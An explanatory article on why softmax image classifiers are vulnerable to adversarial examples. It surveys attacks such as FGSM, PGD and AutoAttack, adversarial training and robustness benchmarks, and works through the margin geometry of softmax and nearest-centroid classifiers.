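# Why softmax classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether changing the classifier helps

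## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Such a network can be split into two parts just before its last layer. The first part, the feature extractor, turns the image x into a vector of numbers z, the features. The second part is a linear layer that gives each class a score, called a logit. The logits are s = Wz + b, where W holds one row of weights per class and b one constant per class. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the network returns the class with the largest logit. The linear layer and the softmax together make up the softmax classifier.

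Training normally adjusts the weights of both parts to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. In terms of logits, the loss is −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j). It falls as the correct logit increases relative to the others but never reaches zero, so widening the gap lowers the loss even on images the network already classifies correctly.

Networks with softmax classifiers can be very accurate on new images and still give a wrong answer with high confidence after a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input. Some researchers blame the softmax classifier and the way it arranges the features, and try to replace it. Others focus on the layers before it, or try to clean the image before it reaches the network. Comparing these approaches requires an agreed measure of robustness, which researchers have found surprisingly hard to get right.

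### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called such altered images "adversarial examples". For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network classify x + r as l while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The exact problem is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) and tuned the weight c by line search. They tested networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), AlexNet (trained on photographs from the ImageNet dataset) and a very large network trained on YouTube images. For every image they tried, they found a misclassified near-copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. AlexNet classified every altered image in one randomly chosen set as "ostrich".

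Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two disjoint halves, trained two differently shaped networks on the first half and a third on the second, and tested the adversarial examples for one network on the other two. At their original size, the examples from the first network caused 26.2% errors on the other network trained on the same half and 5.9% on the network trained on the other half, compared with 2 to 3% for noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes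 to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. The weakness therefore cannot be just an accident of one training run or one sample of data, although the original-size examples were much less effective on the other networks.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers can stretch a perturbation (a Lipschitz constant). The bound for the final linear layer is 4. The bounds for the seven layers before it range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 198,000. Most of the possible amplification is therefore in the layers before the classifier, which is an early hint that the vulnerability might arise there. However, these worst cases need not occur together, and a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule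 them out.

### Norms, budgets and attackers

An adversarial example for an image x of class y is usually defined as an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong although δ is small, meaning ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation budget ε has a different meaning under each norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so under an L∞ budget an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε.

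*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defences with fixed perturbation budgets, which have become standard. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, the L∞ budget is 4/255. The budgets are meant to be small enough that no perturbation within them changes the image's true class.

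An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can only query the model, and sees either the probabilities or just the predicted class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue for white-box tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, citing the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. A defence can draw fresh random numbers for each image and keep them secret, but the attacker is allowed to know their distribution.

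Researchers don't treat small-norm perturbations as a full model of real attackers, who may rotate an object, put a sticker on it or change the lighting. Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

### The linear account

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to explain why such small changes matter. They rejected the early guess that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too nonlinear.

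A linear score w·x over n inputs, such as the pixels of an image, changes by w·η when a perturbation η is added to x. If no entry of η may exceed ε in absolute value, the score rises most when η = ε sign(w), which moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each input then adds ε|w_i|, so the score rises by ε Σ|w_i|, which equals εmn if the weights have average absolute value m. For fixed ε and m, the increase is proportional to the number of inputs.

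A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, about 0.031, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the score changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the score is the difference between two logits, that shift multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 2.6. If each input instead moves by ε with a random sign, the contributions largely cancel, and the score typically moves by ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far, and random signs would need steps larger than the whole range of a pixel to match it.

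In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found an adversarial perturbation for about 90% of test images. They then tested each of those images with 2,000 random perturbations of up to twice the Euclidean size of its adversarial one. Only 0.17% of the images changed class under any of them. With random perturbations of up to five times the size, the share was 2.6%. They also proved that the chance of random noise pushing a point across a nearby flat decision boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. A classifier that is robust to random noise may therefore still have adversarial examples close to nearly every image.

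Under the linear account, a softmax classifier should be vulnerable even without hidden layers, and experiments show that it is. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled linear softmax classifiers trained directly on MNIST pixels. With light weight decay (a penalty on large weights), an average distortion of 0.062 reduced such a model's accuracy to zero, close to the 0.058 needed for a network with two hidden layers. Much heavier weight decay raised the required distortion to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues caused a shallow softmax classifier on MNIST to make errors 99.9% of the time, with average confidence of 79.3%. Their L∞ budget of 0.25 was large, but they note that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits.

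This does not show that the final layer of a deep network is at fault, because that layer receives features rather than pixels. For a small perturbation δ, the gap between a wrong logit s_i and the correct one s_y changes by roughly (w_i − w_y)·Jδ, where w_i and w_y are rows of W, and J, the Jacobian, gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. The weight difference comes from the classifier and J from the feature extractor, and together they correspond to w in the linear account. Carlini and Wagner found support for this linear approximation. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

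### How attacks search

If a network is close to linear around an image, one step is often enough. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For a two-class linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation. It raised the error of one such model, which classified 3s and 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes direction as the image changes.

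Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. After every step of size α it projects the image back into the set of allowed images, which for the L∞ norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture leaves open which loss the attack should maximize, a choice that has turned out to matter a great deal.

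Cross-entropy is the obvious loss for an attack to use, but its gradient shrinks when the network is nearly certain of the correct class. The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weight −(1 − p_y) on the correct class and p_i on each wrong class, so every weight approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it can push p_y so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to exactly zero. This is one reason defences with unusual logits can defeat a cross-entropy attack without being robust.

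A logit-difference loss avoids the softmax. Its simplest form is max_{i≠y} s_i − s_y, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, attacks using a loss of this type needed an average L2 change of 3.47, compared with 4.35 for attacks using a loss based on cross-entropy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) divides the difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits doesn't affect the loss.

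### Adversarial training

The same search can serve as a defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for network weights θ that solve a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images the attack produces. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed versions.

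For a linear model with two classes, y = ±1, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε Σ|w_i|, so the model needs a margin larger than that on every image. It has few ways to achieve this because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observe, a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training image and also give different outputs for different images. A deep network can in principle do both, and adversarial training pushes it to do so. This training changes the feature extractor as well as the classifier.

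Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version with the one-step attack, which cut the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they had, and found that the networks needed considerably more capacity than for ordinary classification. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on the leaderboard now reaches 75.28%. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison for the same CIFAR-10 setting, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

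### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Figures such as 46% and 75.28% estimate robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so researchers report the share of images still classified correctly after the strongest attack they tried. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower the figure. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, though often a loose one.

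The gap between reported and true robustness is widest under gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients from the attack but does not remove the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking, some by using operations with no derivative, some by adding randomness, and some by running so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

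Attack results can reveal gradient masking. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does. An attack allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, since it can replace the image altogether. If a test violates any of these expectations, the attack is probably failing.

For this reason Carlini and colleagues treat adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence, as the core of any evaluation. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, almost all of which had already faced adaptive attacks from their own inventors. They needed no new techniques, only simpler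 attacks with better-chosen losses. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test with nothing for the user to tune. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the rescaled logit difference. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the models' developers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

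The reason for using four attacks is clearest in the results for individual models. The table gives Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results for three defences, at L∞ budgets of 8/255 or very close to it. The defences are adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practise it, a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, and "k-winners-take-all", a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero.

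| Accuracy (%) | Mądry and colleagues | Atzmon and colleagues | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14 | 81.30 | 79.28 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 39.99 |
| PGD, logit difference | 44.28 | 41.16 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 40.73 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 40.22 | 18.50 |
| Reported by the inventors | 47.04 | 43.17 | 52.4 |

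On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point, and the reported accuracy was only three points too high. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples, but Croce and Hein showed that it works again if the logits are divided by a constant. On k-winners-take-all, the black-box attack beats all the gradient-based ones, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Accuracy on that model fell further, from 18.50% to 7.40%, when Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of the one AutoAttack uses. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever its black-box attack does noticeably better than the others.

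RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and lists a lower figure beside it when someone finds a stronger attack. To keep the ranking reliable, it accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that randomise or purify the image, so the leaderboard alone cannot show how such defences compare with changes to the classifier.

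*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are so easy for simple detectors to spot that they would rarely succeed in practice. This objection is fair for deployed systems with a detector in front of the classifier, but it doesn't address the classifier's own mistakes. AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack alone is weaker evidence than robust accuracy that also holds up under a serious adaptive attack.

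### Two places to put a defence

A classifier-side defence changes the final layer, its loss or the intended arrangement of the features. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including the classifier-side defence in Pang and colleagues' *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy*. This defence replaces the usual loss with one that pulls the features of each class towards a centroid fixed in advance.

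An input-side defence puts a preprocessing step g in front of the unchanged trained network f, so the system computes f(g(x)). The step should change ordinary images very little, g(x) ≈ x, while removing the adversarial part of altered ones. Athalye and colleagues give the example of Guo and colleagues (2018), who denoise the image before classifying it. Adversarial training belongs to neither group because it changes how the whole network is trained, and researchers have combined it with defences from both groups.

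## What theory says the final layer can and cannot do

How much a classifier-side defence can help depends on how changes to pixels affect features, because the attacker changes the pixels while the defence rearranges the features. Simple geometry makes this relationship precise. It also shows that a softmax classifier and its most popular replacement, which picks the nearest class centroid, have the same kind of decision boundary.

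### From the feature margin to the input margin

The boundary between classes i and j is the set of feature vectors for which their two logits tie:

(w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j = 0

This is a single linear equation in z. Its solutions form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The vector w_i − w_j is perpendicular to the hyperplane, so the shortest path from z to the boundary runs along that vector. The length of the path is

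(s_i − s_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

With more than two classes, several such hyperplanes enclose the region of class i. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack based on this geometry, shows that the smallest change that fools a linear classifier is the projection onto the nearest hyperplane. The feature margin is therefore the distance to that hyperplane. It may not be the boundary with the class that has the second-largest logit, because the distance also depends on the length of w_i − w_j.

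Suppose a two-class classifier has no biases and the feature vector is z = (3, 1). If w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1), the logits are 3 and 1. The logits differ by 2 and the length of w_1 − w_2 is √2, so the feature margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41. If w_2 is (−1, 0) instead, the logits are 3 and −3, the length of w_1 − w_2 is 2, and the margin is 6/2 = 3. Pointing the weight vectors in opposite directions more than doubles the feature margin without moving the features.

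An attacker has to cross the boundary by changing pixels. As in the linear account, a small change δ to the image changes the logit gap by about (w_i − w_j)·Jδ, where J is the feature extractor's Jacobian. That is the same number as Jᵀ(w_i − w_j)·δ, so the vector Jᵀ(w_i − w_j) gives the rate at which the gap changes with each pixel. The smallest Euclidean change that closes the gap points along this vector, and its length is the input margin:

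input margin ≈ (s_i − s_j) / ‖Jᵀ(w_i − w_j)‖

In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018), Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues also derive the formula for other norms. For an L∞ budget, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, the same sum that appears in the linear account.

The two margins differ only in their denominators. Let u be the vector w_i − w_j rescaled to length 1, so that it points straight across the boundary. The gain in that direction is ‖Jᵀu‖, the furthest the features can move along u per unit of change in the image. Dividing one formula by the other gives

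input margin ≈ feature margin / gain

A defence can therefore enlarge the input margin by enlarging the feature margin or lowering the gain, but worsening one can cancel an improvement in the other. If the gain in the example is 1 for both sets of weights, the new weights raise the input margin from 1.41 to 3. But a network trained to suit the new weights will generally have a different feature extractor. If training raises the gain by the same factor as the feature margin, about 2.12, the input margin is 3/2.12 = 1.41, the same as before.

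The new weights can reduce robustness even when the feature extractor stays the same, because a change to the input moves the features further in some directions than in others. Suppose only one pixel matters, and raising it by one unit raises the first feature by 3 and the second by 2.5. Under the original weights, the logit gap is z_1 − z_2 = 2 and changes by only 0.5 per unit, so the attacker has to lower the pixel by 4 units. Under the new weights, the gap is 2z_1 = 6 but changes by 6 per unit, so 1 unit is enough. The feature margin has roughly doubled, but the input margin has fallen to a quarter of its original size. The original boundary was safer because the two features rise and fall together, so their difference hardly responds to the pixel.

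Cross-entropy depends only on the logits, so it rewards a large numerator regardless of the denominator. Elsayed and colleagues built a training loss from the whole fraction and applied it at the input and at hidden layers. Training took 20 to 60% longer, and the networks withstood the attacks available at the time better than ordinary networks did, by up to 14% on CIFAR-10. These tests predate AutoAttack, so they are stronger evidence for the idea than for the size of the improvement.

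The formula assumes that the network is linear between the image and the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) accounts for the error in this assumption. Along a fixed direction, the exact distance to the boundary has the same form as the linear estimate, except that the numerator also contains the difference between the two logits' linearisation errors. Once that difference is as large as the logit gap, the estimate is useless. In networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, each image sits in a polytope within which the network is exactly linear, so the formula is exact until the attack leaves that polytope. The formula fails worst under gradient masking, where the network is almost flat at the image but steep a short step away. J is then tiny, so the formula greatly overestimates the margin. The formula is therefore useful for reasoning about defences, but they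 still have to be tested with attacks.

### Why feature margins alone prove little

Feature margins also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If we multiply every feature by a constant c and divide every weight in W by c, the logits, probabilities and predictions stay the same for every image. But ‖w_i − w_j‖ shrinks by a factor of c, so every feature margin becomes c times as large. With c = 10, the features in the example become (30, 10), the weights become (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the feature margin grows from 1.41 to 14.1. The input margin doesn't change, because J is multiplied by c, which cancels the division of W by c.

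Such rescaling is easy. A ReLU unit whose input grows tenfold gives ten times the output, so multiplying the weights and biases of the last hidden layer by 10 makes the features ten times larger. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, note that the same kind of rescaling is possible for any pair of neighbouring layers. To correct for this, they divide each margin by the square root of the features' total variance over the training set, which measures how widely the features spread.

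This correction removes the effect of a common scale, but each feature can also be rescaled separately. If only the first feature in the example grows tenfold, and the weights on it shrink to match, the feature vector is (30, 1), the weights are (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), and the margin is 1.99. Again, no prediction changes. The spread of the features also changes, but generally not by the same factor as the margin, so even a corrected feature margin depends partly on how the network happens to represent its features.

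Measurements by Jiang and colleagues show that one network can have larger margins than another at the hidden layers but smaller margins at the input, which is what an attacker changes. The researchers compared convolutional networks that all fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly but had test accuracies between 55.2% and 85.1%. The most accurate network had larger corrected margins at the hidden layers than the least accurate one, but slightly smaller margins at the input. The least accurate network had learned from training data with 20% corrupted labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

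### A softmax classifier is a nearest-centroid rule

Many classifier-side defences replace the linear layer with class centroids and assign each feature vector to the nearest one. The change is smaller than it looks. Expanding a squared distance gives

−‖z − w_i/2‖² = −‖z‖² + w_i·z − ‖w_i‖²/4

and rearranging it gives an expression for the logit:

w_i·z + b_i = −‖z − w_i/2‖² + (b_i + ‖w_i‖²/4) + ‖z‖²

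The last term adds the same number to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. That leaves a squared distance to the centroid w_i/2 and a per-class offset, b_i + ‖w_i‖²/4. This identity holds for any weights, biases and number of features. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, use it to treat the ordinary softmax classifier as one member of a family of distance-based classifiers.

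In the example with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centroids are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and both offsets are 0.25. The squared distances from z = (3, 1) are 7.25 and 9.25. They differ by 2, which is the logit gap.

Conversely, scoring classes by negative squared Euclidean distance to any set of centroids is equivalent to using a linear layer. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, expand −‖z − c_i‖² for a centroid c_i and drop −‖z‖², which is the same for every class. This leaves 2c_i·z − ‖c_i‖², a linear layer with weights 2c_i and bias −‖c_i‖². They still found that squared Euclidean distance worked well for learning new classes from a few examples, and suggested that the feature extractor can learn all the non-linearity the task needs.

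The offsets are the only difference between the two rules. When they are all equal, the classifier divides feature space into a Voronoi diagram, in which every point belongs to its nearest centroid (*Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams*, 2022). Unequal offsets give a power diagram, where each boundary keeps its direction but shifts towards one of the two centroids. With K classes and n features, plain centroids have Kn parameters and a softmax classifier has Kn + (K − n − 1), according to Bemporad's *Piecewise linear regression and classification* (2021). For 1,000 classes and 512 features, the softmax classifier has 487 more. For 10 classes and 512 features, it has 503 fewer, because many different sets of centroids produce the same boundaries.

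### Equally long centroids

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, give a version without offsets in which all the centroids are equally far from the origin. They leave out the biases, since a constant extra feature can stand in for them, and add the same vector v to every row of W to obtain the centroids Z_k = w_k + v. Every logit then changes by v·z, which makes no difference to the prediction. If v makes all the Z_k equally long, the largest inner product z·Z_k belongs to the nearest centroid, because

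‖z − Z_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·Z_k + ‖Z_k‖²

and only the middle term varies from class to class.

The proof needs such a v to exist. Setting the length of Z_1 equal to the length of each other centroid gives one linear equation per remaining class:

2(w_1 − w_l)·v = ‖w_l‖² − ‖w_1‖²

For c classes and d features, there are c − 1 equations in d unknowns. The equations can contradict one another even when d ≥ c − 1, so a solution may not exist, although Hess and colleagues conclude from this assumption that one does. For example, with three classes, two features and weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the first equation requires the first entry of v to be −1/2 and the second requires it to be −1. A solution would require a circle through all three weight vectors, which is impossible because they lie on a line.

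The theorem is correct if the differences w_1 − w_l are linearly independent. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always meet this condition when d ≥ c − 1, so the requirement matters little for most networks with more features than classes. The theorem does not cover a network with 512 features and 1,000 classes, although Pang and colleagues' identity still applies.

The title's comparison with k-means clustering applies to only part of the algorithm. K-means alternates between assigning points to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its points. A softmax classifier does the assignment, but nothing in it places the centroids at the means of the features, and they may be far from any real image's features.

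### What a change of distance can add

For fixed features, replacing a softmax classifier with a nearest-centroid classifier in Euclidean distance adds no new kind of boundary. Every boundary is still a hyperplane, and a linear layer could produce any nearest-centroid classifier. Any improvement in robustness must therefore come from something other than a new kind of boundary.

Any added robustness from a centroid-based classifier may come from training. A loss that pulls features towards centroids gives the feature extractor different gradients than cross-entropy does, which may lower the extractor's gain. The robustness may also come from a different choice of centroids, which moves the hyperplanes, or from rejecting inputs whose features are far from every centroid. Rejection adds a new kind of boundary, because a limit on distance encloses each centroid in a ball. Hess and colleagues'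 Gauss network can reject inputs this way because its confidence falls with distance from the centroid. An attacker who knows the rule must then move the features into a wrong class's ball instead of anywhere beyond a hyperplane, and how hard that is again depends on the gain.

The equivalence holds only when each class has one centroid and all classes use the same measure of distance. With several centroids per class, a class region can be non-convex or split into separate pieces, which a linear layer cannot produce. If the distance scale differs between classes, the boundaries are curved, and Pang and colleagues show that they are spheres for some of these classifiers.

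### Confidence grows with the length of the features

A softmax classifier can assign high confidence to features far from every centroid. Without biases, doubling z doubles every logit and every gap between them. In the example, z = (3, 1) gives a gap of 2 and a confidence of 88%. The vector (6, 2), in the same direction, gives 98%, and (15, 5) gives 99.995%. Yet (15, 5) is more than 15 from its centroid at (0.5, 0), while the two centroids are only 0.71 apart. A nearest-centroid rule with a softmax over squared distances is the same function, so its confidence also depends only on the differences between the squared distances, however large the distances are.

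Training encourages this growth, because the cross-entropy loss for a correctly classified feature falls steadily as the feature lengthens. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) proves this for fixed feature directions and weights. Pang and colleagues argue that the softmax therefore encourages features to scatter when they should cluster, although they note that batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network, stops features from growing without limit. Their theorem on this scattering assumes that distance is measured on a different scale for each of the two classes, which isn't the case in an ordinary softmax classifier. For the ordinary classifier, they make the weaker remark that features with similar losses lie between two parallel hyperplanes, and that the loss doesn't otherwise affect where between them the features gather.

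A classifier can become more confident without becoming more robust. Suppose the feature extractor multiplies all its outputs by 5, while the final layer's weights stay the same and there are no biases. The confidence in the example rises from 88% to 99.995%, but the input margin is unchanged because the logit gap and every entry of J both grow fivefold. The same scaling raises the confidence of an adversarial example that has crossed the boundary, which helps explain why networks can assign such high confidence to wrong answers.

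*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for pixels. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives a ReLU network's confidence in some class towards 100%. A network whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps around the training points instead gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. The ReLU theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but real pixels have a fixed range and adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary images. The result therefore applies to confidence far from the data and does not address the input margin.

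### Three routes to fragility

Hess and colleagues use their centroids to bound the smallest change that can fool a network. Let f(x) be the features of an image x in class k, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, so that a change Δ moves the features by at most L‖Δ‖. If the altered image x̃ = x + Δ falls in class l, then

‖Δ‖ ≥ (‖Z_l − Z_k‖ − ‖f(x̃) − Z_l‖ − ‖f(x) − Z_k‖) / L

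The proof uses the path from Z_k to f(x) to f(x̃) to Z_l. This path is at least as long as the straight-line distance from Z_k to Z_l, and its middle leg is at most L‖Δ‖. Subtracting the lengths of the outer legs from that distance and dividing by L gives the lower bound on ‖Δ‖.

A small change to an image can therefore fool the classifier only if the feature extractor has a large Lipschitz constant, the centroids are close together, or the features of the original or altered image lie far from their centroid. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the extractor can amplify a change in any direction, and it depends on the layers before the classifier. Classifier-side defences try to control the distance between centroids and the spread of features around them.

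The bound is useful for listing possible causes of vulnerability, but it is a weak guarantee. It contains f(x̃), which nobody knows before the attack, and it is often negative, in which case it rules nothing out. For example, with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are already equally long, z = (3, 1) is 2.24 from its centroid, while the centroids are only 1.41 apart. The numerator is therefore negative wherever the attack ends, even though the feature margin is a sizeable 1.41.

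However, predictions don't fix the positions of the centroids. The points (3, 1) and (1, 3) are also equally long and produce exactly the same boundary. With these as the centroids, the distance from z to its centroid is zero. For an attack that just reaches the nearest boundary point, (2, 2), the numerator is 2.83 − 1.41 − 0 = 1.41, which is the true feature margin. The inequality holds for any two points in feature space, because the proof doesn't require the Z_k to be centroids. Distance from the centroid therefore clearly explains fragility only if training has tied the features to particular centroids, which softmax training does not do. Hess and colleagues note that their centroids can have negative entries, which ReLU features can never match.

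A tighter argument avoids the unknown f(x̃). In a plain nearest-centroid rule, if the centroid of class k is a distance D from the nearest other centroid, it is D/2 from the closest boundary. Features at a distance r from the centroid of class k are then at least D/2 − r from any boundary, so the attacker must change the input by at least (D/2 − r)/L. Lipschitz certificates build on bounds of this kind to prove that a prediction cannot change within a given radius.

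### How much the simplex arrangement gains

If well-separated centroids help, the best arrangement maximizes the distance between the closest pair. The centroids' lengths have to be fixed, because rescaling could otherwise make that distance arbitrarily large. Hess and colleagues state that equally long centroids are furthest apart when they are orthogonal. This is true if centroids cannot have negative entries, as with the class means of ReLU features, because the inner product of two such vectors cannot be below zero. Without that restriction, the centroids can be slightly further apart.

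The simplex arrangement separates C class vectors of equal length by the largest possible equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between every pair. Two classes point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle around the origin, and four form a regular tetrahedron. No other arrangement of equally long vectors puts the closest pair further apart. If each vector has length r, the squared length of their sum is Cr² plus the inner products of all ordered pairs of different vectors. Since this can't be negative, the average cosine between two different vectors is at least −1/(C − 1), and the closest pair's cosine is at least the average. The arrangement needs at least C − 1 features.

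The distance between two vectors is r√(2C/(C − 1)) in the simplex arrangement and r√2 in the orthogonal one, so the simplex distance is larger by a factor of √(C/(C − 1)). For 2 classes it is 41% larger, which is the difference between the two sets of weights in the worked example. For 10 classes it is 5.4% larger, for 100 classes 0.5% and for 1,000 classes only 0.05%. If the gain of the feature extractor and everything else stayed the same, moving from orthogonal centroids to a simplex would increase the margins of features at the centroids by 5.4% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and by 0.05% for an ImageNet classifier.

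Even this advantage depends on measuring length from the origin. Subtracting the mean from a set of orthogonal vectors of equal length turns them into a simplex without changing the distances between them. A nearest-centroid rule depends only on where the centroids lie relative to the features, so for 10 classes, orthogonal centroids work just as well as simplex centroids if they are 5.4% longer and the features can move with them.

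A larger improvement is possible when the original centroids are badly arranged. If two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, have equally long centroids only 60 degrees apart, a ten-class simplex would increase the distance between them by 49%. The improvement possible in a real network has to be measured, especially since ordinary training tends towards a simplex in its late stages, a tendency known as neural collapse.

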